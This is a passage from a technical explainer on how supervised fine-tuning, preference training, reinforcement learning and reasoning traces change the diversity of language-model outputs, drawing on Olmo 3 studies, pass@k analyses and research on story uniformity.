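| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93 |

Nearly all of the Think line's loss of diversity came in the stage that trained it to imitate example reasoning traces and answers. The loss in that stage ranged from 45% on an instruction-following test to 80% on one-sentence news summaries. Differences in temperature do not explain this loss. Running the base model at 0.6 instead of its recommended 1.0 lowered its diversity by about 11% on average, so the later losses would have been larger if measured against the base model at 1.0.

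Karouzos and colleagues think that the likely cause is the narrow origin of the examples. The two "teacher" models that wrote them were QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Supervised fine-tuning pushes a model's probabilities towards those of its examples, so the variety of the examples limits what it can learn. The entropy identity from the previous section shows how tight the limit is. If $T$ is the teacher that wrote an example and $Y$ is the response to a given prompt, then

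$$H(Y)=H(Y\mid T)+I(Y;T)\le H(Y\mid T)+\log_2 m$$

for $m$ teachers. Using two teachers adds at most 1 bit to the average entropy of their individual responses, and eight would add at most 3. If the teachers give similar answers, the gain is smaller, and the researchers note that these two come from related lines of training. The variety of each teacher's own responses may therefore matter more than the number of teachers.

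The Instruct line offers some support for this explanation. Its fine-tuning started from the Think checkpoint whose diversity had already fallen to 38% of the base model's. Diversity rose to 62% of the base level during fine-tuning on about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources, including several GPT models, then fell to 39% and 34% in later training stages. The broader data seems to have restored much of the diversity that the narrow data removed.

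However, the study did not vary the number of teachers alone. The Instruct examples also had no traces and included different kinds of tasks, and any further training might loosen habits that a model has just learned. Preference training then removed most of the recovered diversity, and the Instruct model ended slightly less diverse than the Think model. Karouzos and colleagues advise developers to use more teachers, but acknowledge that doing so may only slow the decline.

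They attribute the different effects of preference training to how varied each model's responses were beforehand. If a model already gives nearly the same response every time, the better and worse responses in a training pair are both close to its usual one, so the training changes little. The Instruct model's responses still varied widely, and preference training removed the less likely ones.

Reinforcement learning had no consistent effect on diversity. It slightly increased the Think model's diversity on most tasks, but in the Instruct model it removed 37% of the base model's diversity on grade-school word problems in one stage. The RL-Zero models kept 93% of the base model's diversity on average, from 88% for one rewarded on code to 99% for the one rewarded for following instructions. Training with checkable rewards evidently does not have to make outputs uniform. But the RL-Zero models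 also learned much less, solving between 50% and 61% of the word problems, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for the finished Think model. Some of their diversity may have survived because the training changed them so little.

### Suppressing the trace

The stage-by-stage losses show when diversity disappeared, but at every stage the Think models were also reasoning before they answered. To find out whether reasoning was holding diversity down, Karouzos and colleagues ran the three Think checkpoints again with an empty trace already written at the start of each reply, so that the model would go straight to its answer. They report that diversity did not recover, and conclude that the narrowing is in the weights rather than in the act of reasoning. The argument has three premises:

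1. Inserting an empty trace stops the model from reasoning and does nothing else that affects diversity.
2. If reasoning were narrowing the outputs, they would become more varied once it stopped.
3. The outputs did not become more varied.

Premise 3 is the easiest to check, and it is only partly true. The table shows semantic diversity for the base model and the finished Think model. For the summaries, it also shows how often a judge model preferred them to a reference summary, first with reasoning and then without.

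| Task | Base | Think | Think, no trace | Preferred to reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of Reddit posts | 0.353 | 0.161 | 0.323 | 38% → 13% |
| Summaries of news stories | 0.279 | 0.091 | 0.220 | 98% → 50% |
| One-sentence news summaries | 0.451 | 0.092 | 0.167 | 96% → 74% |
| Average of the other 12 tasks | 0.313 | 0.118 | 0.118 | |

Without a reasoning trace, summaries of Reddit posts regained more than four fifths of the diversity they had lost, and summaries of news stories regained about two thirds. Diversity rose on all three summarization tasks at all three stages of training. The quality of the summaries fell sharply at the same time, so much of the regained diversity may come from bad summaries and not be worth having.

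On the other 12 tasks, removing the trace left average diversity unchanged, but raised it on some tasks and lowered it on others. Diversity roughly halved on one set of programming problems, from 0.117 to 0.060, and rose slightly on stories. For mathematics, the embeddings also gave different results from the classifier that judges whether outputs imply or contradict one another. On grade-school word problems, the classifier's diversity score rose from 0.70 to 0.87 when the trace was removed, towards the base model's 1.08. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this rise to more varied wrong answers, which is consistent with their separate analysis of correct answers.

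Premise 1 is doubtful because the Think model, unlike Qwen3, had not been trained to answer after an empty trace. The researchers call the intervention "out-of-distribution", meaning unlike anything in training. Accuracy on geometry problems fell from 51% to 20% when the trace was empty, which could be due to the missing reasoning or to the unfamiliar format. The unfamiliar format could also affect diversity, by making the model's answers erratic or by making it fall back on its most common answer.

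Olmo 3 may have kept reasoning with thinking off. In the experiments by Lei and colleagues, models with thinking off moved their working into the visible answer on nearly every open-ended mathematics problem. If Olmo 3 did the same, the mathematics results compare reasoning inside a trace with reasoning outside it, which would help explain why diversity hardly changed.

Premise 2 doesn't account for the possibility that training and reasoning each narrow the outputs. The Think model's diversity on word problems had fallen to 0.061 by the end of fine-tuning, so turning off reasoning might make little visible difference even if reasoning also narrows the outputs. A fairer test would add reasoning to a model whose direct answers are still varied and check whether its answers become less varied.

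The Instruct model supports the conclusion better than the suppression test does. It answers directly by design, needs no unfamiliar format, and kept only 34% of the base model's diversity. Outputs can become this uniform without the model reasoning before it answers. Outside summarization, turning off the Olmo 3 Think model's reasoning is unlikely to bring back much variety, and it makes many answers worse.

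Learning to reason could still be the cause. The Think model was trained to imitate reasoning traces, and the Instruct model was trained from a Think checkpoint. To separate the effect of training on traces from the effect of narrow data, researchers would need to train two copies of the base model on the same prompts and final answers, with the traces included for only one. They could then run each copy with and without reasoning.

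The conclusion may not apply to other models either. Olmo 3 is one family, and these checkpoints are small by current standards. When asked for a random number, Qwen3 gave a single answer with thinking off and a wider spread with thinking on. The weights were the same, so at least in that case the variety depended on the mode. Thinking also made the stories more alike in one of Qwen3 and Olmo 3.1 and less alike in the other.

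Finally, the scores cover only final answers. That is the right choice for measuring what users would see, but a model could reach one answer by 16 different routes and still score zero for diversity. It may also bias the comparison between lines of training, because Karouzos and colleagues describe removing traces only from the Think models' outputs. If the base and RL-Zero models wrote their working as part of the answer, differences in the working counted towards their diversity, while the same differences in the Think models' traces did not.

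## Removing errors compared with losing valid answers

The diversity scores for Olmo 3 count every difference between outputs, including the difference between a right answer and a wrong one. A model therefore scores lower if it stops making mistakes or if it stops giving some of its right answers, though users lose something of value only in the second case.

Suppose somebody asks a model 16 times for a prime number between 10 and 20. The right answers are 11, 13, 17 and 19. The table shows the model's answers before a change in its training, and two ways the change could have made it more accurate.

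| | Right answers | Wrong answers | Accuracy | Entropy, all answers (bits) | Entropy, right answers (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 11, 13, 17, 19, once each | 12, 14, 15, 18, three times each | 25% | 2.81 | 2 |
| Variety of errors lost | 11, 13, 17, 19, twice each | 15, eight times | 50% | 2 | 2 |
| Variety of right answers lost | 13, eight times | 12, 14, 15, 18, twice each | 50% | 2 | 0 |

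Accuracy doubles and overall entropy falls by 0.81 bits whether the model still gives all four primes or gives only 13, so telling the two cases apart requires measuring variety among the right answers alone.

### Diversity among correct outputs

Karouzos and colleagues did this for six tasks on which a program can check the answer. They marked each of the 16 outputs per prompt as correct or incorrect and calculated semantic diversity twice, over all the outputs ($D_a$) and over the correct ones ($D_c$), using only prompts with at least two correct outputs. The gap, $D_a-D_c$, is the diversity that comes from errors. The part of a loss that persists among correct outputs is then

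$$\frac{D_c^{\text{base}}-D_c^{\text{trained}}}{D_a^{\text{base}}-D_a^{\text{trained}}}$$

On grade-school word problems, for example, diversity fell from 0.172 in the base model to 0.051 in the finished Think model over all outputs, and from 0.135 to 0.050 over correct ones. The drop over correct outputs (0.085) is 70% of the drop over all outputs (0.121). This ratio can exceed 100%, so it isn't strictly a share. In the last row of the example with primes, entropy fell by 2 bits among right answers but by only 0.81 bits overall.

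The paper's text gives 83.4% for IFEval, a test of following instructions, 57 to 64% for the three mathematics tasks, 38% for a set of programming problems called MBPP, and less than 10% for another called HumanEval. Its tables of scores imply somewhat different figures:

| Task | All outputs, base → Think | Correct outputs, base → Think | Persists, as reported | Persists, from the scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
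| IFEval | 0.349 → 0.196 | 0.333 → 0.187 | 83.4% | 95% |
| Word problems | 0.172 → 0.051 | 0.135 → 0.050 | 57–64% | 70% |
| Algebra | 0.146 → 0.062 | 0.119 → 0.059 | 57–64% | 71% |
| Geometry | 0.198 → 0.122 | 0.145 → 0.091 | 57–64% | 71% |
| MBPP | 0.291 → 0.089 | 0.196 → 0.064 | 38% | 65% |

Most of these differences are modest, but for MBPP they change the conclusion. The finished Instruct model's scores on that task imply that 62% of the loss persists and 38% does not, so the two figures may be reversed in the text. If so, most of the narrowing on MBPP was among working programs.

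The high figure for IFEval makes sense because its instructions constrain the form of a text and leave most of the content open. Many different texts can satisfy them, so filtering out the failures removes little variety. IFEval is the closest of the six tasks to everyday writing, and nearly all the variety lost on it was among acceptable responses.

A mathematics problem has a single right answer, so $D_c$ measures differences in how the outputs present and explain it. Like the overall scores, it excludes differences within the Think model's traces. More similar explanations don't matter to someone who only wants the answer, but a student who didn't understand one explanation might want a different one.

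The low figure for HumanEval is the least reliable because the base model solved only 14% of these problems in 16 attempts, while the Think model solved 96%. The two values of $D_c$ therefore come from largely different problems, and the few the base model solved were probably the easiest, with little room for different solutions. Karouzos and colleagues also compared the structure of correct programs by breaking the code into its grammatical parts. By that measure, diversity fell slightly on HumanEval, from 0.59 to 0.53, but on MBPP it fell from 0.93 to 0.59.

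The researchers conclude that Olmo 3's Think models keep more variety among correct answers than its Instruct models do, despite losing more variety overall during fine-tuning. But the finished models differ little, and Instruct is sometimes more varied. Think scores higher for variety on IFEval (0.187 against 0.155) and marginally higher on algebra, geometry and MBPP. Instruct scores higher on word problems (0.074 against 0.050), and its correct programs are structurally more varied on both programming tasks. Olmo 3 did not clearly lose more valid answers when trained to reason than when trained to answer directly.

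The act of reasoning did not reduce the variety of the Think model's correct outputs on the three mathematics tasks. When the researchers suppressed the model's reasoning trace, its correct outputs became no more varied on any of the tasks. On geometry they became less varied, with $D_c$ falling from 0.091 to 0.064.

### Coverage and pass@k

Another way to look for lost answers is to give a model several attempts at each problem and count a success if any of them is right. The share of problems solved this way is the model's coverage, and researchers report it as pass@k, where k is the number of attempts. Checking exactly k samples per problem would give a noisy result, so they usually draw a larger number, n, and calculate what would happen on average with k of them. Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?*, give the standard unbiased estimator.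 If $c_i$ of the n samples for problem i are right, then over N problems

$$\text{pass@}k=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[1-\frac{\binom{n-c_i}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right]$$

The fraction is the probability that k samples picked at random from the n are all wrong. With 4 right answers among 16 samples and k = 4, 495 of the 1,820 ways to pick four samples include no right answer. Pass@4 is therefore 1 − 495/1,820, or 0.73. The shortcut 1 − (1 − 4/16)⁴ gives 0.68, and on average it underestimates the true value.

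Those are the numbers for the "before" row in the primes example. Both improved models have 8 right answers out of 16, so each has a pass@4 of 0.96, even though one has lost three of the four primes. Pass@k measures whether a model can reach a right answer, not how many different right answers it gives.

Pass@k can still show a loss that accuracy misses. For example, a model might have a 10% chance of solving each of 100 problems on any attempt. After training, it always solves 60 of them and never solves the other 40. Its pass@1, or ordinary accuracy, rises from 10% to 60%. But the original model would solve more problems than the trained one if given nine attempts at each, and more than 99% of them if given 50, while the trained model would stay at 60%.

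The Olmo 3 study measured coverage with 16 attempts. The table gives the percentage of problems solved by the base model, by the Think model with its trace suppressed, and by the Think model reasoning normally. CRUXEval tests whether a model can predict a program's output, and TruthfulQA questions each invite a common misconception.

| Task | Base | Think, no trace | Think |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 75.6 | 68.2 | 78.8 |
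| Geometry | 50.3 | 38.8 | 59.7 |
| HumanEval | 14.0 | 84.1 | 95.7 |
| MBPP | 54.0 | 50.8 | 58.0 |
| IFEval | 74.1 | 88.0 | 91.7 |
| CRUXEval | 61.0 | 71.4 | 65.5 |
| TruthfulQA | 28.5 | 16.8 | 19.3 |

The Think model's outputs were much less diverse than the base model's on all seven tasks, yet it solved more problems on six of them. On the seventh, TruthfulQA, it lost right answers. The last two columns compare the same weights with and without a written trace. Writing a trace increased coverage on every task except CRUXEval, though some of that gain may only reflect the model's unfamiliarity with the empty-trace format.

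### The dispute over reinforcement learning

Sixteen attempts may be too few to find answers that a model gives only rarely. Yue and colleagues allowed up to 1,024 in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025), which started a long argument. As Yang recounts in *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026), they found that reinforcement learning with checkable rewards raised pass@1, but that the base models scored higher when given hundreds of attempts. The base models could solve nearly every problem that the trained models could, and on two sets of mathematics problems, only 0 to 1% were solvable by the trained model alone. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training adds no reasoning that the base model cannot already produce.

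The base models in this dispute also write out their reasoning, so the dispute is about how a certain kind of training affects a model that reasons. It does not settle whether the model would have better coverage if it answered directly.

Vision-language models, which answer questions about images, show a similar reversal after far fewer attempts. In *All Roads Lead to Rome* (2026), Tian, Zou and colleagues compared four such models trained by reinforcement learning with their base models. The trained models solved more problems with one attempt, but the base models solved more with up to four. On geometry questions, a trained model tended to set up equations every time, whereas its base model sometimes tested the possible answers instead. When the researchers ran the training themselves, the model's reasoning became much less diverse within the first 20 steps, before it had seen much of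 the data.

Several papers from 2026 try to explain the loss. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that reinforcement learning can only strengthen what the model samples. If every attempt at a problem fails, there is no successful trace to reinforce, so the model learns nothing from the hardest problems. Strengthening the common solutions to other problems can also make rare ones disappear. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) locates the loss in borderline problems, which the base model solves only occasionally. If a model solves a problem 2% of the time and training samples eight attempts, there is an 85% chance that all eight are wrong. Training can make the model settle on a wrong approach before it samples a correct one.

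Both accounts imply that different training could avoid the loss. The curriculum paper argues that a model needs added structure to learn from rewards on hard problems, and that with this structure it can go beyond its base model. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports broader coverage from evolution strategies, which try random changes to a model's weights, than from the most common reinforcement learning method. Yang also cites a 2025 study in which prolonged reinforcement learning expanded the set of problems a model could solve.

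Yang's own study, from October 2026, questions what the gains in pass@1 consist of. Reasoning models work under a limit on the number of tokens they may write, and a model that reaches the limit before answering scores zero. A trained model may therefore do better just because it finishes in time. Yang compared 20 released models with the reasoning models they had started from, on physics and mathematics, drawing eight answers per problem, and divided each change in accuracy into three parts:

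- finishing, or answering before the tokens run out;
- reliability, or being right more often once finished;
- reach, or solving problems that the base model finished and got wrong in all eight tries, minus the same thing in the opposite direction.

Under tight limits of about 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, finishing made up 82% of the change. Yang took problems on which the trained models had done better at the 4,000-token limit and gave the base models 64,000 tokens. The base models' accuracy rose from 44% to 80%, above the trained models' 68% under the tight limit. Reliability on physics rose for all 16 models whose bases already had enough room. Reach never contributed more than 2.1 percentage points on any of the four sets of problems. Yang then checked 144 physics problems that only a trained model had solved, and the result held up for about five of them (3.5%).

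These findings support the view that reinforcement learning mainly makes a model better at giving answers it could already find. They are weaker evidence about lost coverage. Eight attempts are too few to detect answers that appear once in several hundred. Reach is also a net figure, so a value near zero could hide losses that were offset by gains. And unlike Yue's main cases, all 20 starting models had already learned to write long traces.

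### Variety within each problem

Nguyen and colleagues argued in May 2026 that training data can cause a loss of coverage whatever the training method. They focus on points where a solution could reasonably continue in several ways and nothing in the text so far indicates which will work. A training example usually shows only the successful continuation, with no reason for choosing it. The model can't learn a sound rule for such choices, so it may pick up an accidental cue and become confident in whichever continuation that cue is associated with.

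To test this, they fine-tuned two small models on puzzles in which one chain of calculations leads to the target and others lead to dead ends. When the example solutions worked forwards, the models had to choose a chain at the first step without knowing where it led. Pass@1 improved throughout training, but pass@k for larger k rose and then fell. The models ended up highly confident in their first step whether it was right or wrong. When the solutions worked backwards from the target, the models had no such choice to make, and coverage stayed almost perfect. Coverage also survived in forward solutions that gave a short reason for each choice, so working forwards did not itself cause the loss. The same contrast between forward and backward solutions appeared with reinforcement learning.

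Their next experiment bears more directly on variety. They assembled two sets of solutions to grade-school word problems, each with half the solutions in ordinary language and half in Python code. In one set, every problem had a solution in only one of the two styles. In the other, every problem had solutions in both. Write $M$ for the style and $X$ for the problem. The identity used earlier for traces and answers gives

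$$H(M)=H(M\mid X)+I(M;X)$$

The total entropy, $H(M)$, is 1 bit for both sets. When each problem has only one style, the variety within a problem, $H(M\mid X)$, is zero, and the whole bit is mutual information. When each problem has both styles, $H(M\mid X)$ is 1 bit. Someone who asks a model the same question many times sees only the variety within a problem.

On new test problems, the model trained with one style per problem increasingly favored a single style for each problem, and its pass@k at high k rose and then dropped sharply. The model trained with both styles per problem kept a balanced preference and lost little coverage. A dataset can look varied as a whole and still teach a model to respond to each prompt in only one way. Karouzos and colleagues advise using more teachers, but if each teacher answers different prompts, the model may only learn to predict which teacher a prompt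 belongs to.

Nguyen and colleagues recovered some of the lost coverage without retraining the model. They picked the first token of each response at random from the model's eight most likely first tokens, then let the model continue normally. Late in training, this gave substantially higher pass@k than ordinary sampling, and it worked better than raising the temperature, especially with 8 to 32 attempts. The model could still produce the alternative solutions, but its usual choice of first token had made them less likely. These experiments used models with about 0.5 and 1 billion weights, so larger models may behave differently.

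### Recalling facts with and without thinking

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, February 2026), a study of factual recall, found evidence against the idea that trained reasoning gains its accuracy by giving up rare right answers. If it did, turning reasoning on should make a model more consistent but reduce its chance of ever being right on hard questions. The researchers tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as where the band Oasis played its first gig. They collected eight responses per question at temperature 1, with and without thinking. Each question had one right answer, so any variety among the graded answers came from errors.

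The researchers wanted to know whether thinking helps a model find a fact or merely makes it guess more widely. Suppose a model names the same wrong venue eight times without thinking, but gives two right answers and six assorted wrong ones when it thinks. Thinking has made it more likely to be right at least once, but it still isn't reliable. The researchers therefore estimated how many questions a model would probably get right at least once in a new set of eight responses, then repeated the estimate for stricter requirements. For example, a question passes at the seven-out-of-eight level only if the original sample has at least seven right answers.

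Thinking increased the number of questions answered correctly at least once for every model reported. When a question had to be answered correctly more often to count, the results depended on the type of model. In six models trained to think, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5, thinking also increased the number of questions answered correctly nearly every time. It reduced that number in three sizes of Gemma 3, which reasoned only because they were prompted to. GPT-4.1, also prompted, improved modestly on both measures.

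So the models trained to think became more uniform by replacing wrong answers with right ones, without losing coverage. Calderon and colleagues believe that thinking helps these models retrieve facts they have already stored. Thinking recovered 40 to 65% of the facts that a model could complete in their original Wikipedia context but could not reliably recall when asked directly, and fewer than 20% of those it could not complete even in context. However, we can learn little from eight samples about right answers that appear less than about 10% of the time, and the dispute over reinforcement learning is about those answers.

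For Gemma 3, step-by-step prompting mainly made the responses more varied. This may be because the prompt adds many random choices before the answer, while the model has not been trained to reach the same conclusion from different traces. This explanation is consistent with Welch and colleagues' finding that prompting image models to reason did not systematically make their repeated answers agree more often. But the models trained to think also differ from Gemma 3 in size, data and other training, and Calderon and colleagues call the pattern suggestive rather than conclusive.

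If the pattern holds, experiments that prompt an ordinary model to reason step by step are a poor guide to how a thinking mode affects variety. Prompting Gemma 3 to reason gives someone who can check many answers a better chance of finding a correct one, but makes any single answer less reliable. On factual questions, trained thinking improved both.

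## Stories, open-ended answers and writing style

Short stories have no correct answer, so researchers can't measure variety among correct stories as they can among correct programs. They can instead check whether more varied stories are worse, and measure variety in plot separately from variety in style. Reasoning could affect plot more than style, because the model can choose a plot in its reasoning trace before it writes the first sentence.

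### How researchers compare plots

*Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* mainly concerns plot. The researchers took 44 prompts from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people post story ideas and amateurs write them up. They chose popular human stories of 200 to 300 words and paired those posted within 15 minutes of each other, so that neither author was likely to have influenced the other. Ten models then each wrote two stories per prompt.

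The judges decided which of two stories was closer to a reference story written from the same prompt. Human judges had to consider theme, the course of events and the outcome, and ignore style, names, setting and length. Two people judged each of 100 triplets and agreed on 86% of them. The larger comparisons relied on three automated methods, which agreed with the human judges 77 to 82% of the time.

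The researchers used these choices to calculate each source's self-similarity, which is the percentage of cases in which a candidate from the same source as the reference was chosen over one from a different source. A model whose two stories are no closer to each other than to anyone else's would score 50%. Most of the larger models scored between 80% and 90%, while the human authors scored only 30.8%, which means that a human story usually had more in common with a model's story than with another person's. The researchers conclude that the strongest models write a generic, average story that resembles many individual human stories but lacks what makes each of them different.

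Self-similarity also depends on the competing stories. In separate comparisons with GPT-5 as the judge, the human stories scored 6.8% against four leading models and 50.0% against three small Olmo models, whose plots were less like anything people had written. A model's score can therefore change even if its own stories stay just as similar to one another.

### Stories with thinking on and off

Qwen3's self-similarity was 89.8% with thinking on and 83.5% with thinking off. The weights were the same, so the difference comes close to showing the effect of thinking mode on plot. But each score is based on 88 stories and a few hundred comparisons between them. Even if those comparisons were independent, the 6.3-point gap would be only a little over two standard errors, and they aren't, because they reuse the same stories and prompts.

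The judge in this experiment was a small model trained on GPT-5's decisions. GPT-5's instructions also covered setting, tone and style, which the human judges' instructions did not, so the small model might have responded to prose as well as plot. To check, the researchers replaced each story with a summary of its theme, events and outcome. The small model then agreed with the human judges 76% of the time, compared with 77% for the full stories, so it doesn't seem to depend much on style.

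The result for Olmo 3.1 is unclear. The paper describes the Thinking model's self-similarity as lower, "at 93.5 vs 89.8", but if the thinking figure comes first, as it does for Qwen3, the Thinking model's score is higher. The wording is more likely to be right than the order, because the sentence contrasts Olmo with Qwen3 and the researchers go on to say that any effect depends on the model family. In that case, the Thinking model scored 89.8% and its stories were slightly less alike. If the order is right instead, thinking went with more uniform stories in both families.

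In either case, the Olmo figures don't isolate reasoning. They compare the Thinking model with the Instruct model, which had different training.

### Meaning and wording in Olmo 3's stories

Karouzos and colleagues provide the other comparison that uses the same weights. They had each Olmo 3 model write 16 stories for each of 500 prompts. The table shows results for the base model, the two finished models, and the Think model with its reasoning trace suppressed. A contradiction score above 1 means the stories contradict one another on balance. The last row shows how often a judge model preferred each model's story to the base model's.

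| Measure | Base | Instruct | Think | Think, no trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic diversity | 0.540 | 0.202 | 0.199 | 0.245 |
| Vendi score | 6.9 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.8 |
| Lexical diversity | 0.23 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| Contradiction score | 1.16 | 1.02 | 1.12 | 1.09 |
| Preferred to base | – | 97.3% | 97.3% | 93.3% |

The effective number of different stories fell by more than half from the base model to the Think model, while the wording became more varied. Karouzos and colleagues take this to mean that the trained models express much the same content in varied words.

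Part of the rise in lexical diversity may have come from the trained model no longer repeating itself within a story, rather than from greater differences in wording between stories. The measure pools all 16 stories for a prompt, so repetition within a story lowers the score just as repetition between stories does. If each story repeated a single sentence ten times, only about a tenth of the word runs would be distinct, even if the 16 sentences had nothing in common. Base models can fall into such loops, especially at low temperatures, and this one ran at only 0.6.

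The judge's preferences suggest that training made the stories better as well as more alike. The RL-Zero models wrote stories nearly as diverse as the base model's, but the judge preferred their stories only about half the time.

Suppressing the trace raised semantic diversity by 0.046, which is 13% of the difference between the base and Think models. It also raised diversity at the two earlier stages of training, by 0.026 after supervised fine-tuning and 0.018 after preference training. The judge's preference for the stories fell only slightly, from 97.3% to 93.3%, which makes the extra variety more credible than the larger gain on summaries, where the writing became much worse.

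### Does reasoning impose a template?

Karouzos and colleagues suggest that reasoning increases uniformity by imposing "implicit narrative templates" on stories. This is plausible because a model that plans may begin by listing a protagonist, a problem, a twist and a resolution, and such a plan could lead to similar stories however the model words them. The result for Qwen3 is also in the expected direction.

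However, the researchers don't report whether the plans in the traces resembled one another. When they suppressed the trace, the contradiction score also fell slightly, from 1.12 to 1.09, although one would expect removing a template to raise it. The Instruct model writes no trace, yet its stories were as uniform as the Think model's, so if there is a template, a model can evidently follow it without writing it down.

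A more direct test would measure how much variety comes from the plan and how much from the writing that follows. Researchers could have the model write 16 stories from a single trace and compare them with 16 stories that each follow a fresh trace. If fresh traces added little variety, the plans would be interchangeable, as the template explanation implies. Researchers could then read the plans to see what they shared.

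The template could also come from training. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) collected 20,000 stories from four models, including an Olmo thinking model, using requests as simple as "Write a story." At least one of the same 11 words appeared in 88.3% of the stories. "Lighthouse" appeared in 51.2%, "keeper" in 48.1% and the name "Elias" in 26.5%. Claude Haiku 4.5 titled 56% of its stories "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret".

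The models can't simply be reproducing these words at the rate they appear in training data. "Elias" occurs about 53 times per million words in the stories in Olmo 3's post-training data, but 2,428 times per million in the generated stories. Only 3,053 of the 78,958 training stories contain any of the 11 words. The share rises from 3.0% in supervised fine-tuning to 8.0% in preference training and 10.9% in reinforcement learning. Hamilton and Mimno suspect that these small, late datasets influence the models disproportionately, perhaps because training steers models away from copyrighted characters and adult content, which are common in the other stories.

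Two studies of the same small Olmo 3 Instruct checkpoints fit this account. Karouzos and colleagues found that the semantic diversity of stories fell from 0.276 after supervised fine-tuning to 0.225 after preference training and 0.202 after reinforcement learning. In *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, the checkpoint after supervised fine-tuning had the lowest self-similarity of the ten models. Neither result explains why lighthouses in particular became so common. Hamilton and Mimno also did not compare stories with thinking on and off.

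### What a plan could do to one story prompt

An invented example shows how planning could narrow or widen a model's choice of setting. Suppose a user asks the model for a story. When it answers directly, it sets the story in a lighthouse 70% of the time, and in a desert motel, a village school and a night ferry 10% of the time each. The entropy of the setting is 1.36 bits.

Now suppose the model plans first. In its reasoning trace, it might decide that a short story needs a lonely place, a solitary worker and a secret, and settle on a lighthouse keeper. If it does this every time, all the stories take place in a lighthouse and the entropy falls to 0. The model might instead rule out lighthouses as overused. If it then picks each of the other three settings equally often, the entropy rises to 1.58 bits.

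A trace that considers a cliché and rejects it is not evidence of variety. If every trace rejects the lighthouse and chooses the night ferry, each reader gets a less familiar story, but all the stories have the same setting and the entropy of the settings is 0.

### Other open-ended requests

Outside fiction, suppressing the reasoning trace barely changed the variety of Olmo 3's open-ended answers. On Alpaca, a set of general instructions, the finished Think model's semantic diversity rose only from 0.146 to 0.161, and the judge rated the answers about as highly as before. At the two earlier stages of training, suppression lowered diversity slightly. On WildBench, a set of difficult requests from real users, diversity rose from 0.173 to 0.181, while the average quality rating fell from 7.3 to 5.7 out of 10.

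*Creativity Benchmark* (2025), a test of marketing ideas, found no systematic relationship between training for reasoning and the variety of a model's responses to the same prompt. Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview and Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the most varied responses. OpenAI's o3 was about as varied when asked for insights, but only moderately varied when asked for ideas. Grok 3 Beta and two Llama models gave the least varied responses. The models also differed in many ways besides reasoning, which could have hidden an effect in either direction.

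### Register, rhythm and voice

Models can use a wide vocabulary and still write everything in the same voice. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Narrative Flattening*, using 3,353 human stories. Most came from *The New Yorker*, and the rest from guided writing workshops and a self-publishing site. The researchers cut each story off at four points, had four checkpoints of a 32-billion-parameter Olmo model continue it, and compared the continuations with the human-written originals.

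They measured style with embeddings designed to respond to how a text is written rather than what it is about. The human continuations from *The New Yorker* were far in style from those in the other two groups. After all the training stages, the style differences between the three groups were more than 90% smaller in the model's continuations than in the human ones. The model continued literary and self-published stories in much the same style, which was closer to the amateur writing than to *The New Yorker*.

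Here the model adapts its style less to each story, which lowers the mutual information between style and prompt. This loss is different from the one users see when they repeat a single request. A writer who asks a model to continue a distinctive draft would notice the weaker adaptation after one reply.

The rhythm of the stories also became more even. Li and colleagues measured how far the topic moves from each sentence to the next, then divided the standard deviation of those moves by their average. A passage that stays on one subject for several sentences and then jumps, with moves of 1, 1, 1 and 5, scores 0.87, while one with equal moves scores 0. For *The New Yorker*, the human average was about 0.105. The base model's score was 8% lower than that, falling to 15% lower after supervised fine-tuning and about 22% lower by the end of training. Sentences expressing conflict, surprise or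 curiosity also became rarer, and neutral ones more common.

These results are compatible with the rise in lexical diversity that Karouzos and colleagues found, because sentences of the same kind can use different words. But Li and colleagues' results show the effect of training, not of reasoning. All four checkpoints belong to the model's instruction line, and Li and colleagues did not compare continuations with thinking on and off. Even the effect of the first training step is hard to isolate, because the base model received only the text of the story while the later checkpoints received an instruction to continue it.

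There is much less evidence for style than for plot that separates the effects of reasoning from those of training. Karouzos and colleagues compared the wording of stories from the same weights with and without a reasoning trace, and found small, inconsistent differences. Suppressing the trace raised lexical diversity from 0.73 to 0.75 after supervised fine-tuning, but lowered it from 0.83 to 0.81 after preference training and from 0.80 to 0.77 in the finished model. Counts of distinct word sequences also reveal little about register, sentence structure or voice. A more informative test would apply Li and colleagues' style and rhythm measures to Qwen3 with thinking on and off at the same temperature.

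## Reasoning that is told to look for alternatives

In most of the studies so far, models reasoned about a task without any instruction about variety. A prompt can also ask the model to list several options as it reasons and make them differ, or pick one at random. The effect of reasoning on variety may therefore depend more on what the prompt asks the model to do while reasoning than on whether the model reasons at all.

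### Lists and separate samples

Suppose three people each ask for one metaphor from the model that compares time to a river 60% of the time, a thief 30% and a weaver 10%. The chance that they get three different metaphors is only 6 × 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.1, or 11%. No run has access to what the other runs produced. A single run that writes three metaphors in a row can be much more likely to produce three different ones. When the model reaches the second metaphor, the first is already part of the text from which it computes its probabilities, so an instruction not to repeat itself can make a repeat unlikely.

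This helps a person who reads the whole list, but it may not make different people's results more varied. If every run lists the river, the thief and the weaver in that order, and everyone takes the first metaphor, they all get the river and the entropy across users is 0 bits. If each person instead picks from the list at random, the entropy is 1.58 bits.

### Generating ideas in stages

An early experiment with lists came from Meincke, Mollick and Terwiesch (2024), in *Prompting Diverse Ideas*. They tried 35 ways of asking GPT-4 for new products that college students could buy for less than $50. Most of the prompts asked for 100 ideas in one session, and the researchers ran each prompt ten times. The most successful prompt divided the work into stages:

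1. List 100 ideas as short titles.
2. Go through the list and change the ideas to make them bolder and more different.
3. Write a description of 40 to 80 words for each idea.

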